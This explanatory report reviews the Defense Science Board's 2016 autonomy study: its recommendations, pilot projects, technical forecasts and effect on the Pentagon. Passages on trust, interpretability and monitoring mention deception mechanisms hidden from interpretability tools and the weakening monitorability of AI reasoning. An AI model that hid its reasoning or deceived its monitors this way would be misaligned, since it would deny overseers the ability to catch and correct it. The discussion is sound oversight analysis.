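# The Defense Science Board's 2016 Summer Study on Autonomy: what it forecast, what it recommended and what followed

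## What was the study, and what did it tell the Pentagon to do?

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) is a report on how the US military should use machines and software that make decisions for themselves. The Defense Science Board (DSB) was a committee of outside scientists, executives and retired officers who advised the US Secretary of Defense. The Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) did not have to follow their advice. The panel concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in military value. It argued that the Pentagon had to adopt the technology faster and prepare to face enemies who used it, because commercial demand was driving it forward and anyone could buy it. The panel made 26 recommendations, ranging from new ways of testing software to a minefield of robot submarines. It gave very few dates for what it expected to happen, and no probabilities.

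### Origins

The Defense Science Board dates back to the 1950s, and its own history mentions a revised charter in October 1957. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

Robin Murphy and James Shields, who both later sat on the 2016 panel, had led an earlier Defense Science Board task force on autonomy. Their slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), listed among the group's duties a search for opportunities that the armed services had missed. The Board's resulting report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), presented unmanned systems more as a way to extend what people can do than as a replacement for them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy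 for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), the report's main complaint was that the Pentagon made too little use of the technology. ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) listed the obstacles as poor design, badly coordinated research, and machines that commanders had rushed to the field without enough training or support. The 2016 panel still found progress slow, which suggests that the first report had limited effect on the department.

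Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, asked for the new study in a memo that the trade publication Inside Defense dated to 17 November 2014. The request came soon after the launch of the Third Offset, a strategy to regain a conventional edge over Russia and China. Kendall wanted to know which scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered greater autonomy in every kind of warfare. *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014) quoted some of the memo's questions, including what machines could not yet do on their own and when a human had to step in.

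Ruth David, a private consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general at the Software Engineering Institute, chaired the panel, which had 57 other members. Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing, Lockheed and L-3 each had someone on it. Others came from universities and the Los Alamos and Livermore national laboratories, and 14 were private consultants. Six worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which is a university-affiliated research center. Several of the recommendations would give work to centers of this kind.

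Between February and July 2015 the members heard from Kendall, Deputy Secretary Bob Work, managers at DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and companies such as Israel Aerospace Industries. They finished formal information gathering that August at a two-week closed session in Irvine, California, which the Department of Defense announced in *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015). Security reviewers cleared the text on 1 June 2016, the co-chairs signed it on 9 June, and Kendall added a cover memo on 1 August. Inside Defense (2016) gave 1 August as the release date, though C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported the release only on 24 August. A few figures date from early 2016, but most of the evidence was a year old when the public first saw it.

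### What the Board meant by autonomy

The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity, in practice software, that has authority to act within set boundaries. The Board distinguished this from automation, in which a system follows prescriptive rules and cannot depart from them. An autonomous system must be able to compose different courses of action and choose among them based on its goals and its understanding of the situation. The 2012 task force had not made this distinction. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, reproduced the task force's definition, under which an action counted as autonomous if it was "automatic" or, within limits, "self-governing". Bornstein, an Army researcher, was one of the 2016 study's two executive secretaries.

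The Board wrote that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so it preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities, which it sorted into two kinds. Autonomy at rest is software that plans, analyzes or advises, such as a program that recommends cancer treatments. Autonomy in motion acts in the physical world and includes robots and self-driving vehicles.

The study did not always follow its own distinction between automation and autonomy. The Board called an Amazon packing line for books "fully autonomous" and described routine order processing in supply software as essentially autonomous, although both look much like rule-following. The massive swarms in one of its proposals are harder to classify. Each machine would follow a few fixed rules, which is automation by the Board's definition, but the Board declared the swarms autonomous "by assumption".

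The Board took its categories for weapons from a Pentagon directive of November 2012. With a human "in the loop," an operator selects the target and authorizes each engagement. With a human "on the loop," the machine engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human authorization or supervision. The Board pointed out that the directive did not ban fully autonomous weapons but required a much stricter review before anyone could develop them.

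The panel then listed six conditions under which autonomy is useful. It helps when decisions must come faster than people can make them, as in missile defense, or when the data are too plentiful and varied for analysts to read. It also helps when radio links fail, as they do underwater or when jammed, and when many different actions must be coordinated at once, as in an air operations center. Finally, it helps when a mission would endanger its crew or last longer than people can endure.

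These conditions measure how useful autonomy would be if it worked, not how likely it is to work. Some of them also make it less likely to work. For example, jamming makes a self-directing drone more valuable, but it also cuts off the person who might have noticed the drone going wrong.

### The argument about trust

Because of that tension, the Defense Science Board put trust at the center of the study. A system has to be trustworthy when it leaves the factory, and once it is in use, people have to be able to tell whether it is still working within its "envelope of competence" and act if it is not.

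The study's argument starts from the difference between commerce and war. A company can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, as in a robotic warehouse, and can leave the hard parts of a job to people until the technology improves. Above all, companies seldom face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat the product, though the Board acknowledged cyberspace as an exception. Military forces have to expect such an opponent. A commander can therefore learn little from a machine's clean record in a warehouse about how it will behave when an enemy feeds it false signals, and a mistake may kill civilians or friendly troops.

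The Board next considered how a machine differs from the people around it. It may have different sensors, and its software may reach a conclusion in a way no human would. Person and machine can also end up with different goals. The Board cited a group of airliner accidents in the 1990s in which, for example, the crew was trying to hold the approach path to the runway while the flight computer was breaking off the landing. It therefore demanded that machines show their current state, warn of what they will do next, accept correction and keep a record that investigators can read afterwards.

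Software that learns makes all this harder. Conventional testing compares what a system does with a known right answer and then approves that version. A learning system changes with experience, so the system in the field eventually differs from the one that was tested, and many of its tasks have no single right answer. The Board wrote that such systems "will outgrow their initial verification and validation". An enemy could also exploit the system's ability to learn by staging misleading situations until it learned the wrong lesson.

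The Board recommended testing each system for as long as it is in use. Engineers would run thousands of simulated cases, measure performance statistically, check the extreme cases with real hardware, and repeat the process as the software changed. Pentagon procedure made this difficult because it strictly separated tests during development from tests with operators. The Board also suggested giving each machine a training history that its human teammates could use to judge it, much as they might judge a soldier by rank and service record.

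The last step concerns how much people trust the machine. Operators who trust it too much will use it in conditions its designers never planned for, or will stop watching it. Those who trust it too little will leave it unused, or supervise it so closely that the gain in speed disappears. The Board expected both errors to lead to misuse, so it asked for trust that matches the machine's real competence. It did not think a human on standby solved the problem, because a person busy with another task cannot suddenly take over and diagnose a complicated fault. It predicted that without well-founded trust, the military would use autonomy only for missions it could not carry out any other way.

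### Two objections

The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* objected that the Board had not considered catastrophic failure "in any depth", though it also quoted the study's passage about telling whether a system is within its envelope of competence.

The Board warned of "high-regret" outcomes, meaning unintended consequences on the scale of attacks on the wrong people. It wanted red teams (independent groups that attack a design as an enemy would) at every stage from concept to fielding. It listed what a successful intrusion could cause, including wrong targeting and self-destruction. It described a simulator on board a robot that would check each command against a set of rules before the robot carried it out. The Board conceded that nobody could yet predict whether a swarm's collective behavior would help or harm a mission.

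The objection still largely holds. The Board named kinds of failure and prescribed procedures to guard against them, but it did not trace any disaster from the first fault to the final damage, or ask how an error would spread if every copy of a weapon ran the same software. It discussed loss of control in a few sentences of a section on hacking, where it said that calling a machine "out of control" when it overrides its human supervisor is "literally correct, but emotionally loaded". The Board treated public fear of autonomous weapons mostly as a communication problem. In Recommendation 10, it asked each program to explain its safeguards to the public and suggested learning from the Army's programs for destroying chemical weapons.

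Zenko notes in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* that the study discusses fully autonomous lethal weapons in offensive operations but makes no specific recommendation about them. That is right as far as policy goes, but one of the pilot projects was an experimental minefield of what the Board called autonomous lethal undersea vehicles, though with dummy charges.

The other objection, made in *Autonomy and the Future Force* (Massie, 2016), is that the panel explained what autonomy was good for but "omitted a definition" of it. Massie, a Royal Air Force officer on exchange with the US Air Force, was working from a July 2015 draft and quoted its sentence about delegated decisions, which serves as the Board's definition. The published text contains both that sentence and the contrast between autonomy and automation, so this part of the criticism fails.

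Massie's better point was that dividing tasks into mental and physical, as the Board did with autonomy at rest and in motion, is not enough. He wanted a second scale for how novel the surroundings are and whether an adversary is reacting. An airliner's autopilot and a drone hunting for targets are both autonomy in motion, yet people have good reason to trust the autopilot far more. Massie argued that people can give a machine a task and stand back when the outcome is fairly certain, but will want to control every step when it is not. The Board wrote a good deal about adversaries but never made them into a scale for ranking its projects. It came closest when it chose logistics as the place to try out new tests for learning software, reasoning that experts can quickly check a supply plan against known measures.

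### The 26 recommendations

The first 11 recommendations in the Defense Science Board's list are about institutions. Five cover how the Pentagon designs, protects and tests software. The board wanted modular systems that engineers can upgrade piece by piece without retesting the whole, defenses against intrusion from the start of design, new tests for software that learns, testing throughout a system's life, and simulations that are updated as the real design changes. Another recommendation is for the service chiefs to let early experiments shape doctrine. Two more cover career tracks for specialists, exchanges with industry, and closer tracking of foreign and commercial research. Recommendation 10 is about public objections. Recommendation 11 is for immediate work on counter-autonomy, meaning ways to detect, deceive or defeat an opponent's autonomous systems, with a standing red team and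 robotic opponents in training exercises.

The remaining recommendation was on governance. The Board considered a large central office with its own money, like the one the Pentagon had set up to counter roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such offices work quickly, but the services have often struggled to take over what they produce. The Board preferred an executive committee of senior officials from the services and agencies, an arrangement the Pentagon had already used for stealth aircraft.

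The second group consists of ten pilot projects that, in the panel's view, could start immediately.

| Pilot project | Purpose | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cyber-attack warning | Search open sources on a cue from secret intelligence without giving the cue away | $50 million over 3 years |
| 2. Onboard sensor processing | Let an aircraft analyze its own imagery and send only what matters | $80 million over 3 years |
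| 3. Seized media | Draw intelligence from captured phones and computers within hours or days | $20–30 million over 2–3 years |
| 4. Radio spectrum management | Assign frequencies as conditions change, and deny them to the enemy | $580 million ($400 million over 5 years plus $180 million over 3) |
| 5. Sea mine clearance | Find and destroy mines in one trip with no crew in the minefield | $180 million ($60 million a year for 3 years) |
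| 6. Automated cyber-response | Block attacks on networks faster than people can react | $100–150 million ($50 million a year for 2–3 years) |
| 7. Offensive minelaying | Have a very large robot submarine lay a field of smaller armed ones | $60 million over 3 years |
| 8. Drones for ground troops | Give small units surveillance, jamming and strikes on request | $40 million over 3 years |
| 9. Predictive logistics | Plan naval supply from the records of earlier missions | $10 million over 2 years |
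| 10. Rapid-deployment logistics | Move a robotic warehouse and its planners quickly to an unstable region | $30 million over 3 years |

The ten pilot projects would cost between $1.15 billion and $1.21 billion in total over their full terms. Radio spectrum management accounts for about half of that because it combines two programs: prototypes for each service, and a DARPA design for thousands of transmitters across a theater of war. (Zenko gave the total for the cyber-response project as $50 million, but the Board's figure is $50 million a year.) *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy* (Selinger, 2016) described the pilprojects as relatively small, and they were by Pentagon standards. The Board put US defense spending on unmanned aircraft alone at almost $3 billion for 2016.

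The third group is five "stretch problems", goals that the panel called "hard-but-not-too-hard". The panel modelled them on DARPA's Grand Challenges, the prize races for driverless vehicles that the Defense Science Board credited with setting off the investment in self-driving cars. Most of the five would run as repeated competitions open to start-ups and universities, with Pentagon testers, policy makers and operators taking part from the beginning.

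The most ambitious problem is to build an early-warning system for social movements, at about $75 million over four years. Existing programs forecast unrest from correlations, but the Board wanted software that could find the causes and estimate the effect of a given US action. Entrants would qualify by "predicting" a past event that the organizers had withheld from their data. The second problem is an annual contest, at $25 million a year, between swarms of hundreds or thousands of cheap machines that communicate with each other little or not at all.

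Two more problems concern cyber defense. One is to spot large intrusions across household and industrial devices ($80 million over five years), and the other is to build military vehicles that keep working while under cyber-attack ($60 million over six years). In both, the prizes for defenders would be ten times those for attackers, because attacking is easier. The fifth would cut the time needed to draw up a day's air attack plan from 12 hours to one, at $25 million a year until someone succeeded. The three fixed budgets total $215 million, and the two open-ended ones total $50 million a year.

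The co-chairs ranked the institutional changes above any single program, calling them "of far greater importance" and more urgent. This was partly because budgets were tight and the panel had decided against proposing major new programs. The larger reason follows from the panel's view that rivals could buy the same components, which would give the advantage to whoever turned them into working forces soonest. The Pentagon's practice of specifying, testing and buying equipment in sequence was slow and poorly suited to software, so a successful prototype would stall before reaching the troops. The pilots were meant partly as trial runs for new procedures, and the Board warned that they would yield their full value only if the department reformed its procedures at the same time.

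The reasoning is persuasive, but it left the most important advice, the 11 institutional recommendations, without budgets, deadlines or measures of completion. Those recommendations do identify who should act. Each pilot has a price and a term of years, and most also have a named lead organization. It is therefore much easier to check whether the Marines held an exercise with ten drones within three years than whether the Pentagon has acquired "an autonomy-literate workforce".

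## How did its forecasts of machine ability turn out?

The Defense Science Board put its technical forecasts into a single table. It divided the abilities an autonomous system needs into four groups (Sense, Think/Decide, Act and Team) and sorted each group by when the abilities would be ready. These are the main entries:

| Group | Available today | Likely available near term | May be available long term |
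|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Object recognition | Human senses such as smell; perception combined with motor skills | High-fidelity touch; scene understanding |
| Think/Decide | Rule-based decisions on set tasks; learning from training data | Transparent decision logic; learning by doing and watching; anomaly recognition | Skills transfer; general-purpose, idea-based reasoning; judgment; empathy |
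| Act | Route-finding; strength and endurance | Obstacle avoidance; agility and dexterity | Navigation in dense, dynamic domains; control of actuators with many degrees of freedom |
| Team | Rule-based coordination of several platforms | Natural language processing; provably correct emergent behavior | Understanding intent; implicit communication |

The table gives no years or probabilities, so it is hard to prove wrong. A long-term ability that arrives early does not contradict "may be available", and a defender can always say that the near term is not over yet. The fair test is whether the near-term abilities arrived before the long-term ones, as they should have if the Board understood which problems were harder. Here, an ability has arrived once people routinely use it outside the laboratory.

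### Ten abilities in order

Obstacle avoidance was easy to predict, since the same report describes mining vehicles that already had obstacle detection, and consumer drones that could steer around a tree went on sale in early 2016. Natural language processing took a little longer, but people were using machine translation and voice assistants every day by the end of the decade. It has since become good enough to supervise other software. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that developers now commonly have one language model review what another is doing.

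The forecast that machines would learn by doing and watching has partly come true. Software learns very well by trial and error in games and simulations, where it can fail millions of times without causing harm. Robots can learn a household task from human demonstrations, but as of 2025 they did so mostly in laboratories and trials.

Provably correct emergent behavior has not arrived. It would require a proof that many machines, each following simple rules, will together do what their designers want. Engineers can prove such things about simplified models of a swarm, but not about real machines in bad weather and under enemy jamming. The Board conceded that a swarm's behavior was hard to predict, so it is unclear why the table listed such proofs as near-term. Even for a single AI agent, Taylor and colleagues write, developers cannot yet guarantee that it will always behave as intended.

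Several abilities that the Board had forecast for the long term have arrived. Current models can describe a photograph and answer questions about the scene, though they still misjudge distances and miscount objects. Skills transfer is ordinary in software, where one model can translate a letter and then write a program without being rebuilt in between. Robots transfer skills much less. For navigation in dense and changing surroundings, the best evidence is Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, which gave about 14 million rides in 2025, many of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles traffic. However, Waymo maps its cities in advance, and the Board had warned that armies can seldom do that.

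The Board's forecast for fine manipulation is hard to test. It listed "agility, dexterity" as near term and "high degree of freedom actuator control", meaning control of many joints at once, as long term. But a robot hand needs that kind of control to button a shirt, so the order makes sense only if the Board had simple grippers in mind. Legged robots have become very agile, but robot hands were still unreliable with small, soft or unfamiliar objects in 2025.

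The last two of the ten abilities are general-purpose reasoning and transparent decision logic. Machines can now reason generally, but their decision logic is still not transparent, for reasons given below. The study expected each of the five near-term abilities to arrive before each of the five long-term ones, which makes 25 predictions about order. Obstacle avoidance and language processing came before all five long-term abilities, so ten predictions were right. Transparent logic and provable emergent behavior have each fallen behind at least four of the five, so at least eight were wrong. The other seven are too close to call. This record is little better than guessing, but the count overstates the number of separate mistakes because a single technology accounts for most of the long-term abilities that came early.

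### Reasoning came before transparency

That technology is the large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. The Board saw no near-term need for such a general system. It wrote that there was "no need to solve the long-term AI problem of general intelligence" to build valuable applications, because software with a limited scope would do.

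By the end of 2025 general-purpose reasoning was in wide use. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of British government research on more than 30 leading systems, states that AI was matching or surpassing human experts in a growing number of domains. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes systems that take on difficult, open-ended tasks, write and run code, work with other agents and speed up research on AI itself. The Board contrasted "idea-based" reasoning with rule-based decisions on a specific task, and by that contrast current systems plainly qualify, though someone could argue that the Board meant something else by the term.

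The forecast of transparent decision logic would have come true if a tester could trace the steps from input to decision in a system that had learned its behavior from data, and work out where it was likely to fail. The Board must have meant more than software made of explicit rules, which anyone can read, because the table already lists rule-based decisions as available in 2016.

Nobody can do this for the strongest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the research on how neural networks work internally and concludes that "we do not understand how they work". The difficulty arises because engineers specify how a network learns, but not what it learns.

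Researchers have made progress in interpreting neural networks since 2015, when they inspected individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or brackets. One common method now is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a small set of "features", each of which researchers then try to match to a recognizable concept. By mid-2024 they could do this with models that had billions of parameters.

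The second network is a stand-in for the original. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal routes, so the stand-in may contain features that the original lacks. It may also lack features that the original has, which is worse for safety, because researchers could find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in even though the original has one. Barez and colleagues add that current methods leave many behaviors only partly explained, work less well when conditions change and are hard to scale to the most capable models. Researchers have also designed networks that are meant to be readable from the start, but companies still deploy conventional ones.

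Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, which looks much like what the Board wanted. A monitor can read this text and block an action before it does harm, so the Board's forecast deserves partial credit. But a plausible explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision, and the advantage may not last. Taylor and colleagues used pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent. They found many of those properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. The AI Security Institute cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

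The Board therefore predicted these two abilities in the wrong order. It expected tools for judging a machine's competence to be ready before machines could reason about almost any subject. Of its technical errors, this one damages its plan most, because its argument about trust depended on those tools.

### The forecasts it borrowed

The Board also repeated companies' and consultants' forecasts for specific dates to show how fast the commercial sector was moving. These forecasts are easier to check, and most were wrong.

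Two of the study's forecasts came from the Boston Consulting Group. The first was that cars able to drive themselves in limited conditions, such as freeways and traffic jams in good weather, would go on sale in 2016 and might be on the road "in large numbers by 2017". Cars that could steer and brake on a freeway did sell in those years, but their drivers had to keep watching the road. If "drive themselves" means that the driver can look away, the first approved production car came in March 2021, when Honda began leasing a run of 100 in Japan for use in traffic jams.

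The second forecast quoted by the Board, that the global market for autonomous vehicles would reach $42 billion in 2025, can't be judged because the Board did not say what the market included. If it meant driverless cars, the forecast was far too high. At an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo's 14 million rides come to $280 million, less than one percent of the forecast, and adding the Chinese robotaxi services would still leave the total well short. If the market also included driver-assistance features in ordinary cars, $42 billion could be about right.

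The Board took its drone forecast from Amazon, reporting that the company promised to deliver products of up to five pounds, which made up 86 percent of its inventory, by drone "within a few years". Jeff Bezos had announced the plan in December 2013 and said it would take four or five years. Amazon began drone deliveries to customers in two small American markets in late 2022, nine years after the announcement, and had made only about 100 by the following May.

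The Board's forecast for connected devices only partly matches the source it cited. The Board wrote that, by one estimate, more than 50 billion devices would generate over $3 trillion in spending by 2020, and cited a press release from the market research firm Gartner. Gartner (2015) did forecast $3.01 trillion in spending, but only 20.8 billion devices. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* traces the 50 billion figure to people at two companies that sold network equipment: the chief executive of Ericsson, in a 2010 presentation, and Dave Evans of Cisco, in a 2011 paper.

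The real number was much lower. In 2020, the research firm IoT Analytics projected 11.7 billion connected devices for that year, not counting phones and computers, according to IoT Business News' *Global IoT device connections to reach 11.7 billion in 2020*. The Board's figure was more than four times as high, and Gartner's was nearly 80 percent too high. Even with phones and computers included, the world had 21.7 billion active connected devices, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020*. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) puts the total without phones and computers at 21.1 billion by the end of 2025 and forecasts that it will pass 50 billion only by 2035. The Board's proposal for detecting intrusions on these devices still made sense, since 12 billion badly secured devices are reason enough to worry.

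The Board presented IBM's Watson for Oncology, unlike the other examples, as something that already worked. Citing IBM's product page, it said the system had processed over 12 million pages of medical content, including more than 200 textbooks, and could recommend a course of cancer treatment within 30 seconds. These figures do not show whether its advice was good. Internal IBM documents that became public in 2018 described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had cost about $62 million when the hospital put it on hold, and the hospital had never used it on patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in January 2022.

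### Why the errors fell where they did

The commercial forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, which is unsurprising because IBM, Amazon, Ericsson and Cisco all had something to sell. The Board repeated their figures without adjusting for this. Most of the forecasts also concerned equipment that companies had to install or operate in public. A demonstration can work years before a regulator approves the service, and a driverless car must handle rare, dangerous situations that a demonstration can avoid.

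In its technical table, the Board was too cautious about reasoning and too hopeful about transparency, so optimism alone does not explain its errors. Both make sense if it expected engineers to build each ability separately. It put natural language processing in the Team category, as a way for people and machines to communicate, and its proposal for drones to support ground troops suggested giving the drones spoken orders through something like Apple's Siri. Language turned out to be a route to reasoning too, because networks that had learned to predict text on a large enough scale could solve problems that nobody had trained them for individually.

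The Board could hardly have known this, because most of its evidence dated from 2015 or earlier and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared only in 2017. The same change helps explain the failure on transparency. Engineers can usually show how a system reaches a decision when they have built it from parts they specified, but they have no such design to consult when a network has learned nearly everything from data.

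The Board's hopeful forecast for transparency is harder to excuse than its cautious one for reasoning. Neural networks were already hard to interpret in 2015, and the Board knew it. It expected commercial demand to drive progress. Demand did improve what the systems could do, but customers will pay for a system that works even if nobody can explain it. The Board left transparency off its list of areas where the Pentagon could not rely on industry.

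The study offered one direct incentive for explainable models. In its proposed contest to forecast social movements, judges would award a prize partly for how clearly a model explained the causes of events. The Board worried that these explanations would stay "hidden within proprietary code", which suggests it saw secrecy as the main obstacle. Several companies have since published the complete parameters of their language models, but researchers still cannot work out the models' reasoning by reading them.

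## What did the Pentagon do with the advice?

The study's best-documented effect came before its report was public. On 7 November 2015, seven months before the co-chairs signed the report, Deputy Secretary Bob Work described the Third Offset to a defense conference in California. The conference agenda, the Reagan Foundation's *Building Peace Through Strength in Times of Transition and Turbulence* (2015), confirms the date. In the official transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), Work credited two efforts with revealing the strategy's "big idea". They were the Defense Science Board's study and the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, a review of how to fight a great power that had as many guided weapons as the United States and was fighting closer to home. According to Work, every member of the Board's panel had said "we can't prove it, but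 we believe we are at an inflection point" in artificial intelligence and autonomy.

The published report kept both the belief and the caveat, calling the "tipping point" difficult to quantify. Work repeated the claim five weeks later in a speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural* (Work, 2015), again admitting that nobody could prove it scientifically. He also cited a bank's forecast that smart machines would do 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent, though this forecast was no firmer than the commercial ones the Board had borrowed.

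Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset on 15 November 2014, two days before the date of the memo that asked for the study, so the study did not start the initiative. Work had already argued for robotic combat aircraft on carriers in papers he co-wrote in 2007 and 2008, and he briefed the panel in March 2015. He told his December audience that the "remarkable consistency" of the Pentagon's various reviews gave him confidence in the direction. But the reviewers had been talking to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than he suggested.

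The study probably did help settle which technologies the strategy would focus on. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study sponsored by the Pentagon's joint history office, found that some of the strategy's leaders had no fixed view about which to use. After the board's study, Work could cite a panel of outside experts who all favored the technologies he preferred.

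### Putting AI into battle networks

Work explained the military problem most fully in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017). A battle network connects sensors, commanders, weapons and supplies across a theater of war. The United States had dominated warfare with such networks since the end of the Cold War, but China and Russia had nearly caught up. They had also invested heavily in jamming, hacking and attacking satellites to break up American networks.

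Work credited the Defense Science Board with the answer, which was to put AI and autonomous systems into the network itself. Machines would interpret sensor data and pass it to other machines in a common format, while a person watched and stepped in when a decision was needed. This would shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, even with the same missiles. Work expected a sudden jump in effectiveness, but not the 30 or 40 years of superiority that stealth and precision weapons had brought.

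None of the Board's 26 recommendations is for such a network as a whole. The closest are the projects on onboard sensor processing, radio spectrum and air planning, each of which covers one part. In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Navy captain Sadler (2016) warned that machines in almost constant contact with each other would give an enemy more openings to attack or manipulate them. Sadler also expected that the effort to stay ahead of the enemy would reduce direct human control.

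Work divided his idea into five building blocks:

- Learning machines would respond to attacks too fast for people, such as hacking, jamming or missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound.
- Human-machine collaboration would use software to help people make better decisions. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from many sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet.
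- Assisted human operations would equip individual troops with wearable electronics and combat apps.
- Human-machine combat teaming would have crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together.
- Autonomous weapons would operate on the same network as everything else.

The last item soon changed. MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy* summarizes Work's December speech as calling for "semi-autonomous" weapons that could withstand electronic warfare, and Sadler's list uses the same word. The difference is large under Pentagon policy, because a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. In January 2017, Work told Eliason that the department still had to debate how to keep humans in decisions to use lethal force.

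Work's favorite argument for collaboration came from chess. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. He took this to show that a person and a machine together could beat either alone. The example is a weak guide to war, because chess players can see the whole board and their opponents don't jam their computers. It is also out of date, because chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

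Work predicted that within ten years the first "person" through a breach would be a robot. The Pentagon made some progress toward this through the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office it had opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from technology companies. Gentile and colleagues describe how Navy SEALs asked the office for better body armor because the first man into a building was often shot. DIUx instead sent them to five engineers who built a small drone that could fly in, map a room and locate the people inside. The contract cost $1.5 million.

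The Third Offset's budget was larger than this example suggests, though still small for the Pentagon. Sadler reports that the 2017 budget proposal included $18 billion for it over five years, of which $3 billion was for teams of people and machines. The first year's $3.6 billion was about 0.6 percent of the defense budget. It was also three times the full cost of the Board's ten pilot projects, so lack of money alone does not explain why the department did not carry them out as written.

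### What happened after Work left

The name "Third Offset" went out of use after the change of administration in 2017. The new defense secretary, James Mattis, did not use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?*, although he promised that the private sector's influence on the department would grow. Gentile and colleagues report that Mattis saw the Third Offset as a way to obtain new capabilities, not as a strategy.

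Before he left in July 2017, Work ran the strategy through a panel that he chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior intelligence official. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, was a former Boeing executive who preferred to make operations routine. Shanahan chaired the panel only once, for a briefing on an AI program called Project Maven, and the panel last met in June or July 2018. Kathryn Harris, who had worked on the Third Offset, told Gentile and colleagues that the briefing led to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which opened in 2018. If she is right, the study may have contributed very indirectly to the center's creation.

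Gentile and colleagues still judge the Third Offset a success, mainly because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted so many of its ideas. The strategy named China and Russia as competitors, listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies, and acknowledged that private companies now led much of the innovation. Gentile and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a direct link, and they found that the Third Offset produced nothing in its short life that offset Chinese or Russian strength. Much of their evidence comes from interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset and had reason to see their own ideas in the strategy that followed.

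Some of the new offices survived. DIUx awarded contracts an average of 60 days after requesting bids, and the Pentagon made it permanent in August 2018. Its former head, Raj Shah, told the historians that showing the department a faster way to buy mattered more than any of the products. The Board's co-chairs had said much the same about their pilot projects, but DIUx cannot have been their idea because it opened before they published.

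### The institutional advice

Work had credited the study with the Third Offset, but no official gave it similar credit for the later programs. Many of those programs resemble the study's recommendations, but some began before it appeared, and others had obvious causes of their own.

The study recommended an executive committee of senior officials who would make sure that demonstrations had money. Work's panel resembled this, but he had created it in 2014, and it covered the whole Third Offset. Four months after the study's date, Sadler called instead for a central office with authority over purchases, doctrine and training. The closest later body was the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, through which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs managed a drone program called Replicator from 2023. It also covered more than autonomy.

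The Board had asked the Pentagon's operational test office to lead the work on new tests for software that learns. In December 2024, more than eight years later, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Five months later, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the cut would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplicated work. Even if some of the work was duplicated, the cut left about half as many people to apply the manual as the number of systems that needed it was rising. It also went against the Board's advice to keep testing each system while it is in use, which takes more testing than a single approval before fielding.

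Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons changed less. The department reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept its central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It still allowed fully autonomous weapons, subject to senior review before development and before fielding. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to help programs through the review. If a weapon's behavior changes through machine learning, its developers must test it again. That rule matches the Board's concern about systems whose behavior changes after their original tests, though the Board had never asked for a change to the directive.

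### The pilot projects and competitions

The Defense Science Board's proposal for onboard sensor processing called for a drone the size of a business jet to analyze its own imagery, with a better than 90 percent chance of including the target in its transmissions. The drone would then have to find and track surface-to-air missiles in a major Air Force exercise, using only the radio capacity that an enemy was likely to leave it.

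Project Maven dealt with the same flood of video after it reached the ground. Work set up the project in April 2017 to help analysts, who could not watch everything that drones recorded, and units in the Middle East received its first software that December. The software labeled people and vehicles in the video, which saved analysts time but did not help when a link was jammed. The Atlantic Council (2023) classes Maven as a form of human-machine teaming in which the machine has no physical body. The Board would have called this autonomy at rest.

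Maven also met the public objections that the Board had predicted. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. The program continued with other companies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later took over much of it. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on a contract with Palantir for Maven software from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion, compared with the $80 million the Board had estimated for its own project.

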